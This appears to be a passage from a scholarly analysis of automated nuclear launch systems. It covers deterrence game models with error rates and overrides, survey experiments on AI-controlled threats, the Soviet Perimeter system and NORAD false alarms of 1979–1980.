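Now suppose the defender installs an automatic system before the crisis, and the challenger sees it do so. The system retaliates against a challenge with probability 0.99. If there is no challenge, it fires by mistake with probability 0.10. The challenger's expected payoff is now 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.9 from a challenge and −0.10 × 100 = −10 from holding back, since a mistaken launch also means war. The table shows all four combinations.

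| | Challenger holds back | Challenger challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Challenger 0, defender 0, war risk 0% | Challenger +4.5, defender −24, war risk 5% |
| Automatic system | Challenger −10, defender −10, war risk 10% | Challenger −98.9, defender −99.2, war risk 99% |

The challenger holds back, because losing 10 is better than losing 98.9. The defender foresees this and installs the system, because its expected loss is then 10 instead of the 24 it would lose under human control. This is the equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The system stops challenges and cuts the defender's loss by more than half, but it doubles the risk of war from 5 to 10 percent, and any war that occurs starts by mistake.

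The challenger is worse off by 14.5 and would have reason to respond, although the game does not allow a response. If the challenger installed a similar system with the same error rate, and the two systems erred independently, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 19 percent.

### How often the machine errs

As long as the system deters, the war risk equals the error rate, and the defender's expected loss is 100 times that rate.

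| Error rate | War risk, against 5% under human control | Defender's loss, against 24 under human control | Does the defender automate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 | Yes, and war becomes less likely |
| 0.05 | 5% | 5 | Yes, and the war risk stays the same |
| 0.10 | 10% | 10 | Yes, and war becomes more likely |
| 0.24 | 24% | 24 | Indifferent |
| 0.30 | 30% | 30 | No |

If the system's error rate is between 5 and 24 percent, the defender gains from using it even though it makes war more likely, because the defender would otherwise be almost certain to lose 20. The defender makes this choice without any automation bias or misunderstanding of the software.

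The range widens as the defender has more to lose. If yielding meant a loss of 60 instead of 20, the expected loss under human control would be 62, and the defender would accept an error rate of up to 62 percent. This fits with *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It also grants that delegation could lead to more rational decisions, which corresponds to the top row of the table.

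A state may have to keep the system switched on for years to deter one challenge, so even a low annual error rate could approach 10 percent over a single crisis. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in ten years is 9.6 percent. Estimates of the error rate therefore need to specify the period they cover.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence itself. Call the probability of retaliation after a challenge r and the probability of a mistaken launch e. The challenger holds back if

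10 × (1 − r) < 100 × (r − e)

The left side is what the challenger can expect to gain from the defender's yielding, and the right side is the cost of the extra risk of war that a challenge brings. If e equalled r, the right side would be zero and the prospect of war would no longer deter the challenger, since it would face the same risk whether or not it made a challenge. With r at 0.99, this happens only when the machine is nearly useless. When the threat is weaker, e has much less room to rise before it equals r.

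### When the challenger cannot see the system

If the system is secret, the challenger's choice cannot depend on whether the defender uses it. The defender then does better under human control whatever the challenger does. It scores 0 instead of −10 if the challenger holds back, and −24 instead of −99.2 if the challenger challenges. The challenger can work this out, so it expects human control and challenges. The defender scores −24 and the risk of war is 5 percent, the same as if the automatic system did not exist.

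*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) likewise argues that keeping a dead-hand system secret would defeat its purpose if the aim were to convince an adversary that retaliation was certain. But it also gives another possible aim, which is to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to use their weapons or lose them when a warning was ambiguous. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow anyway can wait. The game omits this benefit because its defender never has to act on an ambiguous warning, so secrecy alone doesn't show that building such a system was irrational.

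In practice a challenger might be unsure whether the system exists. If it thinks the probability is q, a challenge is worth 4.5 × (1 − q) − 98.9 × q, and holding back is worth −10 × q. Holding back is better once q exceeds about 0.048, so a challenger that sees around a 5 percent chance that the system exists is deterred. The defender would then do best with a widespread rumour and no system, because it would deter challenges without losing anything. A challenger that understands this will discount the rumour and ask for proof that the system is switched on, which is hard to give for software. The survey experiment in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which found some evidence that automated launch systems make nuclear threats more credible, helps to show how much people believe without such proof.

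### Adding an override

An obvious way to reduce the danger is to let someone stop a launch. If an override stops 85 percent of all launches, whether they respond to a real challenge or a false alarm, the probability of retaliation falls to 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.1485, and the probability of a mistaken war falls to 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. The challenger still holds back, because a challenge is now worth 0.8515 × 10 − 0.1485 × 100 = −6.3 to it and holding back is worth −1.5. The defender's expected loss is 1.5, and the risk of war is 1.5 percent, well below the 5 percent under human control.

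Deterrence would fail if the override were slightly better and stopped more than about 89.9 percent of launches. At 90 percent, a challenge would be worth −0.89 to the challenger and holding back −1.0, so it would challenge. The risk of war would rise to 9.9 percent and the defender's expected loss to 27.9. The defender would therefore be safer with the less reliable override, provided that the challenger knew exactly how reliable it was.

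If the 85 percent is the share of launches that officers decide to cancel, the threat does not deter. After a real challenge, the defender loses 20 by canceling and 100 by launching, so it will cancel every time if it is free to. The challenger expects this and gains 10 without any risk.

The result can hold if 85 percent is instead how often the override works when officers try to use it. The defender then tries to stop every launch, but 15 percent still go ahead, so the challenger can't count on the defender's good sense to prevent retaliation. This is an automated version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." It lasts only while the defender can't secretly repair the override, which the defender has a strong motive to do because each launch it stops after a challenge raises its payoff by 80.

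Ideally, an override would work only on false alarms. Officers would have to tell a false alarm from a real attack within a few minutes, and refuse to use the override if the attack were real. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats dead-hand systems as an example of commitments that need carefully designed fail-safes and oversight. In the game, however, a fail-safe that people can use after a real attack also weakens the threat.

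### Which outcome to count

Researchers studying these arrangements would reach opposite conclusions depending on what they counted. The next table gives the expected results for 1,000 disputes in which a challenge is possible.

| Arrangement | Challenges | Wars after a challenge | Wars by mistake | All wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Visible automatic system | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
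| System that nobody can see | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Visible system, override stops 85% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Visible system, override stops 90% | 1,000 | 99 | 0 | 99 |

Judged by the number of challenges, the visible automatic system looks like a complete success, even though it leads to twice as many wars as human control. To compare the danger, a study has to divide the total number of wars by the number of disputes in which a challenge could have happened, including those in which none did.

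Historical datasets make this difficult. A dataset that records a dispute only after someone has issued a threat or moved troops would contain all 1,000 disputes under human control and none of those under the visible system. The 100 accidental wars would be missing or would look like wars without a preceding crisis. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we observe came about through choices linked to the outcome.

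Even perfect records of nuclear rivalry would contain too few disputes. A standard test would need about 430 of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 5 and a 10 percent risk of war. It therefore makes sense to estimate the model's inputs separately. Surveys and accident records can help researchers estimate the two probabilities. They can estimate the stakes from past crises, as long as the data include the disputes in which nobody acted.

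### Automated signals and wartime accidents

A few published models include automation, but they give the machine different jobs. In Sawada and colleagues' model, the machine sends signals, but a leader still decides whether to fight. Before the defender knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits, by law or by algorithm, to a rule that bases a visible, costly action on its later resolve. The algorithm might order an expensive alert or use up ammunition without hurting anyone. American readiness levels already work a little like this. At one point during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert that day because Moscow would notice at once, even though the bombers were using up large amounts of spare parts.

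The rule saves money because the signal no longer has to be too expensive to fake. In one of the paper's examples, the disputed prize is worth 0.8 to an irresolute defender, and 40 percent of challengers would hold back if they were sure of a fight. An irresolute defender would therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by passing for resolute, so a resolute defender has to spend that much to set itself apart. Once a fixed rule prevents imitation, the cheapest available signal, at 0.1, is enough.

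If the defender will probably be resolute, the best rule is for the irresolute defender to incur the cost and the resolute one to do nothing, which reverses the usual meaning of incurring it. When the defender has an 80 percent chance of being resolute, this rule lowers the average cost from 0.256 to 0.02. The probability of war stays the same, because war still occurs only when a resolute defender meets a challenger that nothing can deter.

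All this depends on the rival knowing the rule and trusting that nobody will change it. A rival that didn't know about the reversal would mistake an expensive alert for a sign of strength when it was a sign of weakness. The algorithm would also have to judge its own government's resolve correctly, which is hard because leaders themselves are often unsure what they would do.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, makes automation a source of accidents during a conventional war. A leader still decides whether to answer a challenge by fighting. Once fighting starts, it can end in a conventional victory or in an unintended nuclear exchange, and the rate of such accidents, n, is higher when launch decisions are more automated. If p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the pace at which conventional fighting ends, the probability of a nuclear exchange is

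n ÷ (n + α ÷ (p × (1 − p)))

Evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for accidents. With α at 1 and n at 0.2, the probability of a nuclear exchange is 4.8 percent when each side has an even chance of winning, and 1.8 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance.

With the stakes of the earlier game, Schram's model gives a very different result from the automatic system above. Suppose the territory is worth 20 to the defender and 10 to the challenger, a nuclear exchange is worth −100 to each side, and ordinary fighting is worth about −1 to each. In an even fight with n at 0.2, war is worth about 3.8 to the defender, more than the 0 it gets by giving up the territory, so its threat to fight is credible. War is worth about −1 to the challenger, which therefore holds back. If automation doubles n to 0.4, the probability of a nuclear exchange rises to 9.1 percent and war is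 worth −0.9 to the defender. The added nuclear danger makes its threat to fight less credible because it would now rather yield, and the challenger, knowing this, takes the territory.

Automation does not always have this effect in Schram's model. If the defender would fight anyway, a higher accident rate helps deter the challenger by making war worse for it. Schram also finds that nuclear risk can push states to use more force early to end a conflict quickly, and suggests that this may explain the Soviet repression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. In Powell's later model, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), leaders also trade off military power against risk, but Schram reads its results as generally predicting restraint.

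### Removing the second strike

In the models so far, a state that holds back is safer than one that attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows what happens when holding back is no safer than attacking. It is about a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work, which it compares to a nuclear standoff.

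In the standoff, a state that waits survives. A state that strikes first wins a prize V if it destroys the other side's arsenal, which it does with probability π, and otherwise suffers a catastrophe that costs D. If the attack itself costs I, striking pays only when V is larger than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 910 when π is 0.1, meaning the other side's second strike is fairly secure. The threshold falls to 102 when π is 0.5 and to about 12 when π is 0.9. Pessimists fear that AI that can find submarines and mobile missiles will raise π in this way. An automatic retaliation system is meant to lower π again by ensuring that a strike on the leadership would not prevent a response.

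In Tan's AGI race, by contrast, if the first state to deploy loses control of its system, the follower suffers the same catastrophe. The term (1 − π) × D, where π is now the probability that the system is safe, therefore appears on both sides of the comparison between going first and following, and cancels out. If the winner takes everything, a state prefers to go first whenever V is larger than I ÷ π. With π at 0.5, that threshold is only 2, however large D becomes. For a prize worth 50, going first has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 − 1 = −26, and following has an expected value of −50. Both states would be better off if neither moved, but each prefers an expected loss of 26 to one of 50. Tan calls the range in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

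The result depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly go ahead. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. A nuclear crisis would resemble Tan's race only if leaders believed they would be attacked whatever they did. The small game has the same weakness, since the harm from war stops restraining the challenger once holding back no longer makes war less likely.

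In the retaliation game, the machine is a tool that makes its owner's commitment easier to believe. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, instead treats AI as a party to the conflict. In that account, war breaks out because the two sides misjudge each other or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein expects both problems to be especially likely between humans and AI, partly because people find AI systems hard to interpret.

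| Model | What automation or chance does | Who decides on war after a challenge | When accidents happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation game | Machine launches | The machine, unless an override works | Before any challenge | Fewer challenges, possibly more wars |
| Powell | Escalation releases a risk of war | Neither side fully controls it | During the crisis | Crises only when resolve is uncertain |
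| Fearon | Nothing is automated | A leader who would pay for retreating | Never | Tying hands pays, with more risk of war |
| Sawada and colleagues | Algorithm sends signals | A leader | Never | Cheaper signals, same risk of war as other sunk costs |
| Schram | Automation raises the accident rate | A leader | During conventional war | Deterrence can become stronger or weaker |
| Tan | States race to deploy AGI | Nobody retaliates | At deployment | The size of the catastrophe does not restrain the race |

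The retaliation game and Schram's model differ mainly in who decides after a challenge and when accidents happen, and researchers can check both points. Military doctrine and operating procedures show how much choice a system leaves to its users. The dates of accidental firings show whether accidents cluster in wartime, as Schram assumes, or also occur in quiet periods. All six models assume that players understand the odds they face, so studying a state that misjudges its own command system requires a different kind of model.

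## Automated nuclear threats tested on citizens and legislators

Researchers cannot observe how likely a real automatic system would be to launch, with or without a challenge, but they can ask the people it would threaten what they think the odds are. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) described a nuclear threat to two samples of British citizens and one of members of parliament (MPs), and varied whether a human or a computer controlled it. They registered their predictions before collecting the data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

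### The scenario

It is 2030 and Russia has invaded Estonia. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another under Article 5 of their treaty. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

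In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, he also announces that AI will launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision, and the agencies confirm that the system is on.

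Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said how much they would support British strikes alongside NATO, which would cross the line.

Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether Putin's threat counts as deterrence or compellence. He wants to prevent strikes that have not happened yet, but he also wants NATO to abandon a promise it has already made. In either case he is using nuclear threats to protect a conquest, which many scholars think rarely works. Pakistan tried something similar in 1999. It sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

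### What citizens and legislators answered

The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 citizens through the survey platform Prolific. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one, and more of them strongly opposed crossing the line (20 percent, against 10.9 percent). Automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia and more supportive of military spending and of keeping British nuclear weapons, but they found no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not, had already pushed the answers close to the ends of the scale.

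Making the threat explicit seems to have mattered at least as much as automating it. In an earlier draft, Schwartz and Horowitz report responses to both an explicit threat and a vague warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. The share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35 percent after the vague warning and 56 percent after the explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Some of this change may have come from asking people the same questions twice, with the vague warning always first.

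The statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide made the contrast very stark, and a real system might include an override. For the second study, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, the researchers dropped that sentence and the matching one about Putin. Citizens still found the automated threat more credible and more prone to accidents. They were also less willing to cross the line, but this difference was not statistically significant. The softer wording may not be the reason, since the same true effect can, by chance, be significant in one sample and not in another. Either way, the evidence that automation makes citizens back down is weaker than the evidence that it makes the threat more credible to them.

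In October 2024 the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 MPs using the softer wording. Because so few MPs were available, the researchers showed each one both versions in random order and compared the answers. Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat, a net shift of ten or eleven MPs. But the MPs rated nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, at around 39 percent.

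| | Citizens, 2023 | Citizens, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both |
| Says who makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 38.5% human-controlled, 39.1% automated (not significant) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
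| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 26.3% human-controlled, 28.2% automated (not significant) |

The small sample probably does not explain why the MPs rated the two threats as equally credible. In the same group, the draft reports a statistically significant 3.6-point rise in perceived nuclear use between the vague warning and the explicit human-controlled threat. A study that could detect 3.6 points would very likely have detected an effect as large as the 12.3 points found among citizens. Such a gap between citizens and MPs is unusual. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects in the public and in elites, and almost 90 percent did not differ in size.

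### Backing down from a threat that seems no more likely

The MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat even though they did not think the computer more likely to launch. One of two explanations Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that the MPs were less sure of their estimate of how likely the computer was to launch, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God even though he may not exist, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

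The comparison is not quite right. If the possible loss were so great that any real chance of it settled the matter, a 38.5 percent chance under human control should have made the MPs back down too. Uncertainty about a probability also doesn't change the expected loss, which is the same for a known 39 percent risk as for one equally likely to be 19 or 59 percent. The explanation works only if the MPs disliked the uncertainty itself, as many people do. Researchers could check this by asking for the highest and lowest plausible figures as well as a best guess.

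The other explanation is that MPs might find it easier to justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary threat. This fits the equal estimates without assuming anything about attitudes to risk. Researchers could test it by telling half of the MPs that their position would become public and the other half that it would stay secret.

The nine-point difference could also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.02, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in fifty if automation had no effect. On the full seven-point scale, the difference in the draft is 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. The draft's table appears to test only for an increase in opposition, and a test for change in either direction would roughly double the p-value to 0.08. Because the MPs saw both versions, they could also have guessed the study's purpose,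 but that would probably have changed their credibility ratings as well.

The citizens' answers show a milder form of the same puzzle. According to the draft, the threat's greater credibility accounts for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down in the first study. Most of the effect therefore came from something else, perhaps the fear of accidents.

That fear should not have made much difference to someone reasoning like the challenger in the retaliation game, who weighs only the extra risk of war that a challenge brings. Automation raised the citizens' estimates of deliberate and accidental use by almost the same amount, so the extra risk from crossing the line hardly changed. Among the MPs, the extra risk fell from 12.2 to 10.9 points, a change too small to mean much. People seem to have reacted to the overall danger rather than to the part NATO could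 avoid by holding back. Either the game leaves out something important about how people respond to automated threats, or quick survey answers are a poor guide to how people would reason in a crisis.

### From a survey to a crisis

Every respondent who got the automated version read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In reality such proof would be hard to get because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their August 2026 summary, a state will not share its source code in case an enemy finds a weakness in it. If people treat the threat as human-controlled to the extent that they doubt the system is on, the 12.3-point effect would shrink to about 6 points when they see a 50 percent chance that it is on, and to about 1 point at 10 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that even a modest chance might make a target consider backing down, but their experiments cannot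 confirm this because they did not vary how certain it was that the system was on.

The two versions also differ in more than who controls the launch. In the automated one, Putin makes a second public announcement, names a more precise trigger and switches a system on, any of which could make him look more determined. A third version, in which he publicly gives missile officers advance authority to fire as soon as radar detects NATO aircraft, could help test whether automation itself matters. If that threat were as credible as the automated one, the effect would come from giving up control, whether to a machine or to an officer.

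Respondents risked nothing by answering. In a real crisis, the prime minister and other NATO leaders would decide, with military advice and missiles possibly on the way. Fear might widen the nine-point difference, or both threats might be so frightening that the difference disappeared. The experiments also tested only one country's reaction to one adversary. Respondents may have been sceptical because Russia has made nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine without carrying them out. But they may also have found this automated system easier to believe in because Russia has built a partly automated one before.

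### How automatic Perimeter was

That earlier system is Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that Perimeter itself is one of several channels for sending a launch order. The name "Dead Hand" refers more loosely to the whole procedure, which worked like this:

1. The early-warning system reports an attack. The leadership can then issue a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to send a launch order but does not launch anything.
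2. Protected command posts wait for the launch order.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and confirm nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, officers there can give the order themselves.
4. Command missiles fly over the country and broadcast the order by radio. Missiles that have survived in their silos then launch without any action by their crews.

Officers still had to make the decision in the third step, but some officials wanted to remove them. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Under the proposal, according to Khodorkovsky (2026) in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially told the adversary it had done so. Belyakov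 would hardly have complained about the neglect of an idea his government had already adopted, so the memorandum is good evidence that the system was not running automatically when he wrote it, though it cannot show what happened later.

Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on an upgrade after 2005, has since written that the system can operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Podvig replies that the capability existed in the 1980s, and that the choice of mode makes little difference in the bunker, because a wire could replace an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on. Podvig worries more about automating the earlier steps, in which people assess the warning and decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

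But officers don't always do what the procedure requires. Podvig himself recounts that the Soviet missile command once sent a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. An automated system would have followed the order without questioning it. The chance that an officer will refuse protects against mistakes but also makes the threat of retaliation less certain.

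### A secret deterrent

Moscow did not tell its adversaries about Perimeter. The American analyst Bruce Blair first made it public, using information from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command and control. A columnist in West Hawaii Today (2012) recalled Yarynich saying that it was "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, since it could deter only an adversary that knew about it. The same was true in the retaliation game. Belyakov's proposal would have met Yarynich's objection, because it included notifying the adversary.

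The system may also have been meant to ease the pressure on Soviet leaders after an ambiguous warning, an aim that secrecy would not have defeated. The evidence for this comes from Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. In handwritten notes that Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) published and translated, Khromov wrote that an order to retaliate could follow only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Leaders who received a warning could issue the preliminary command and wait, without doing anything irreversible.

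Russia is now less secretive about Perimeter. In September 2026, the state broadcaster's news site Vesti quoted the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok as saying that an enemy who paralysed the leadership would never escape retaliation, because Perimeter exists to guarantee it (Tyulyubaeva, 2026). Such statements are much closer to the public announcement in the survey, although they still describe retaliation for a nuclear attack.

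| | System in the survey | Perimeter in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | NATO missiles or strike aircraft | Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, after a preliminary command and loss of contact with the leadership |
| Last decision | A computer | Officers in a protected command post |
| Adversary's knowledge | Public announcement, confirmed by intelligence | No official notice |
| Purpose | To keep NATO from defending an ally | To ensure retaliation for a nuclear attack |

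Given these differences, Perimeter cannot confirm or refute the survey's results. It does show that a nuclear power was willing to automate part of a launch but kept people in the decision even when officials proposed removing them.

### What archives and interviews can settle

Documents and insiders can establish how designers meant Perimeter to work, whether leaders approved an automatic mode and whether they told Washington. Interviews are most useful when researchers can check them against papers from the time. Podvig says he does not remember finding anything in a collection of Soviet documents that contradicted Khromov, although Khromov sometimes refused to answer, citing secrecy. Khalin's claim is harder to judge because he helped build the upgrade he praises and outsiders can't inspect it.

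Procurement records have other limits. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on millions of them to trace building work at Object 1335, a command post inside a mountain in the Urals. Yesina (2026) reported in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that the site received large deliveries of building materials between 2018 and 2024. The deliveries show that Russia was investing in the site, but not what its software can do or who can stop a launch. Podvig also rejects the word "reactivated", because a chronology of the site shows that it never closed. According to the Russian news outlet BFM.ru (2026), *The Sunday Times*, which took part in the investigation, acknowledged it could not confirm the exact purpose of parts of the site.

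Even complete Soviet archives could not show that Perimeter deterred an American attack during the years when Washington did not know about it. Historians would have to look for its effect in American records from after Blair's disclosure. Finding that officials changed a plan because they expected the system to retaliate would support the claim that automation adds to deterrence, while finding that officials knew about the system and planned as before would count against it.

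### A Dead Hand for the United States

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States develop "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to react that an attack might disable American command and control before the president could respond. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many uses for AI in nuclear deterrence, object that using a nuclear weapon is a moral judgement that accountable people must make.

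The British experiments give the proposal only limited support. The threat they tested is hard to believe, because Russia would be starting a nuclear war over NATO's defence of Estonia. Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States, and a threat to retaliate for that is already much easier to believe. An attacker might instead doubt that anyone would survive to give the order. Perimeter's designers addressed that problem with protected command posts, backup communications and officers who had authority to act if the leadership was dead. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise recommend stronger second-strike forces.

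A closer test of the proposal would ask Russian or Chinese officers how likely the United States would be to retaliate after an attack that killed its president. Some would read that surviving American officers could order retaliation, and others that a computer would order it. If both groups gave the same estimate, the computer would add a risk of mistaken launch without strengthening deterrence.

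## False alarms in missile warning and air defence, 1979 to 2003

The danger of an automatic launch system depends partly on how often it would launch in response to a false alarm. No country has published an estimate of that rate. But officers have often had to decide what to do when a computer indicated incoming missiles, and the United States has released enough documents for historians to reconstruct several of these episodes almost minute by minute.

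### How often the warnings came

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the American missile warning system worked. Satellites watched for the heat of a missile's engine, and some minutes later radars on the ground detected the missile itself. A glint of sunlight could cause a false detection by a satellite but would not show up on radar, so each kind of sensor was a check on the other. The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning system from inside a mountain in Colorado. Some also went directly to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

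When a reading looked odd, duty officers at these four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
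| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers thus had to rule out a possible attack about once every four days. Two of the four threat assessments began when sensors detected real objects, a rocket body falling out of orbit in one case and four missiles that Soviet forces fired in training near the Kuril Islands in the other. The other two began with false data inside NORAD's own computers and communications equipment. NORAD staff told the senators that such faults might happen two or three times a year, but they had kept no records of them before June 1980. The official counts are therefore least reliable for the failures that most resemble software errors in an AI system.

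Figures for earlier years are incomplete. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sat in on many of these calls. On 21 June 1978, a threat assessment ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer error at a radar site. In his note to Brzezinski, *Daily Report Item* (Odom 1978), Odom counted it as the third threat assessment that year.

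### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Odom was told by phone that one of three West Coast radars had detected a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was the falling rocket body, but NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, written that day, Odom described wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes (Odom 1979). The rules called for the Pentagon's duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer considered doing so but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

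Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles from submarines alone. A simulated attack from a test had got into the live display. Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the data reaching them directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The conference ruled out an attack in under six minutes, but by then the military had begun to react. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

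Later accounts of that day disagree, so the original documents are worth checking. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but the memo was top secret and he wrote it less than two weeks after the alarm. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way, which fits Brown's account much better.

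During one false alarm, a phone call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning. According to Robert Gates, a former member of his staff, Odom reported first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles, and called off the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter. Gates dated the call to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. June looks more likely, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020.

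After the November 1979 alarm, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that new rules for the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two successive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the computer at a radar site not yet in service treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. No forces reacted on either day. NORAD had given everyone concerned 72 hours' notice of the 6 March test.

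A 46-cent chip caused the 1980 alarms that set forces moving. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message whose missile counts should have read zero, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes the result. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the display in Maryland showed 9,000. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then 200, then 2,020. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already hit.

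Officers at every post soon concluded that the data were false, because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and each post was seeing something different. But within two minutes Strategic Air Command had sent its bomber crews to start their engines, as it did on any ambiguous warning so that the aircraft could escape. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and it left after NORAD had ruled out an attack. Meanwhile, according to a NORAD timeline by Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles, a human error that briefly seemed to confirm the false computer data.

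NORAD's engineers installed software to detect the fault if it recurred. On 6 June, they ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, but the software failed to detect it. The system falsely showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater similarly questioned whether controllers could have handled a real attack that began while they were dealing with stray data. No real attack came, so neither concern was tested, and these cases cannot show how often the officers would have recognised one. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record as a careful one. The cases are still useful as evidence of how officers reached their conclusion, which they did in both November and June by checking the sensors.

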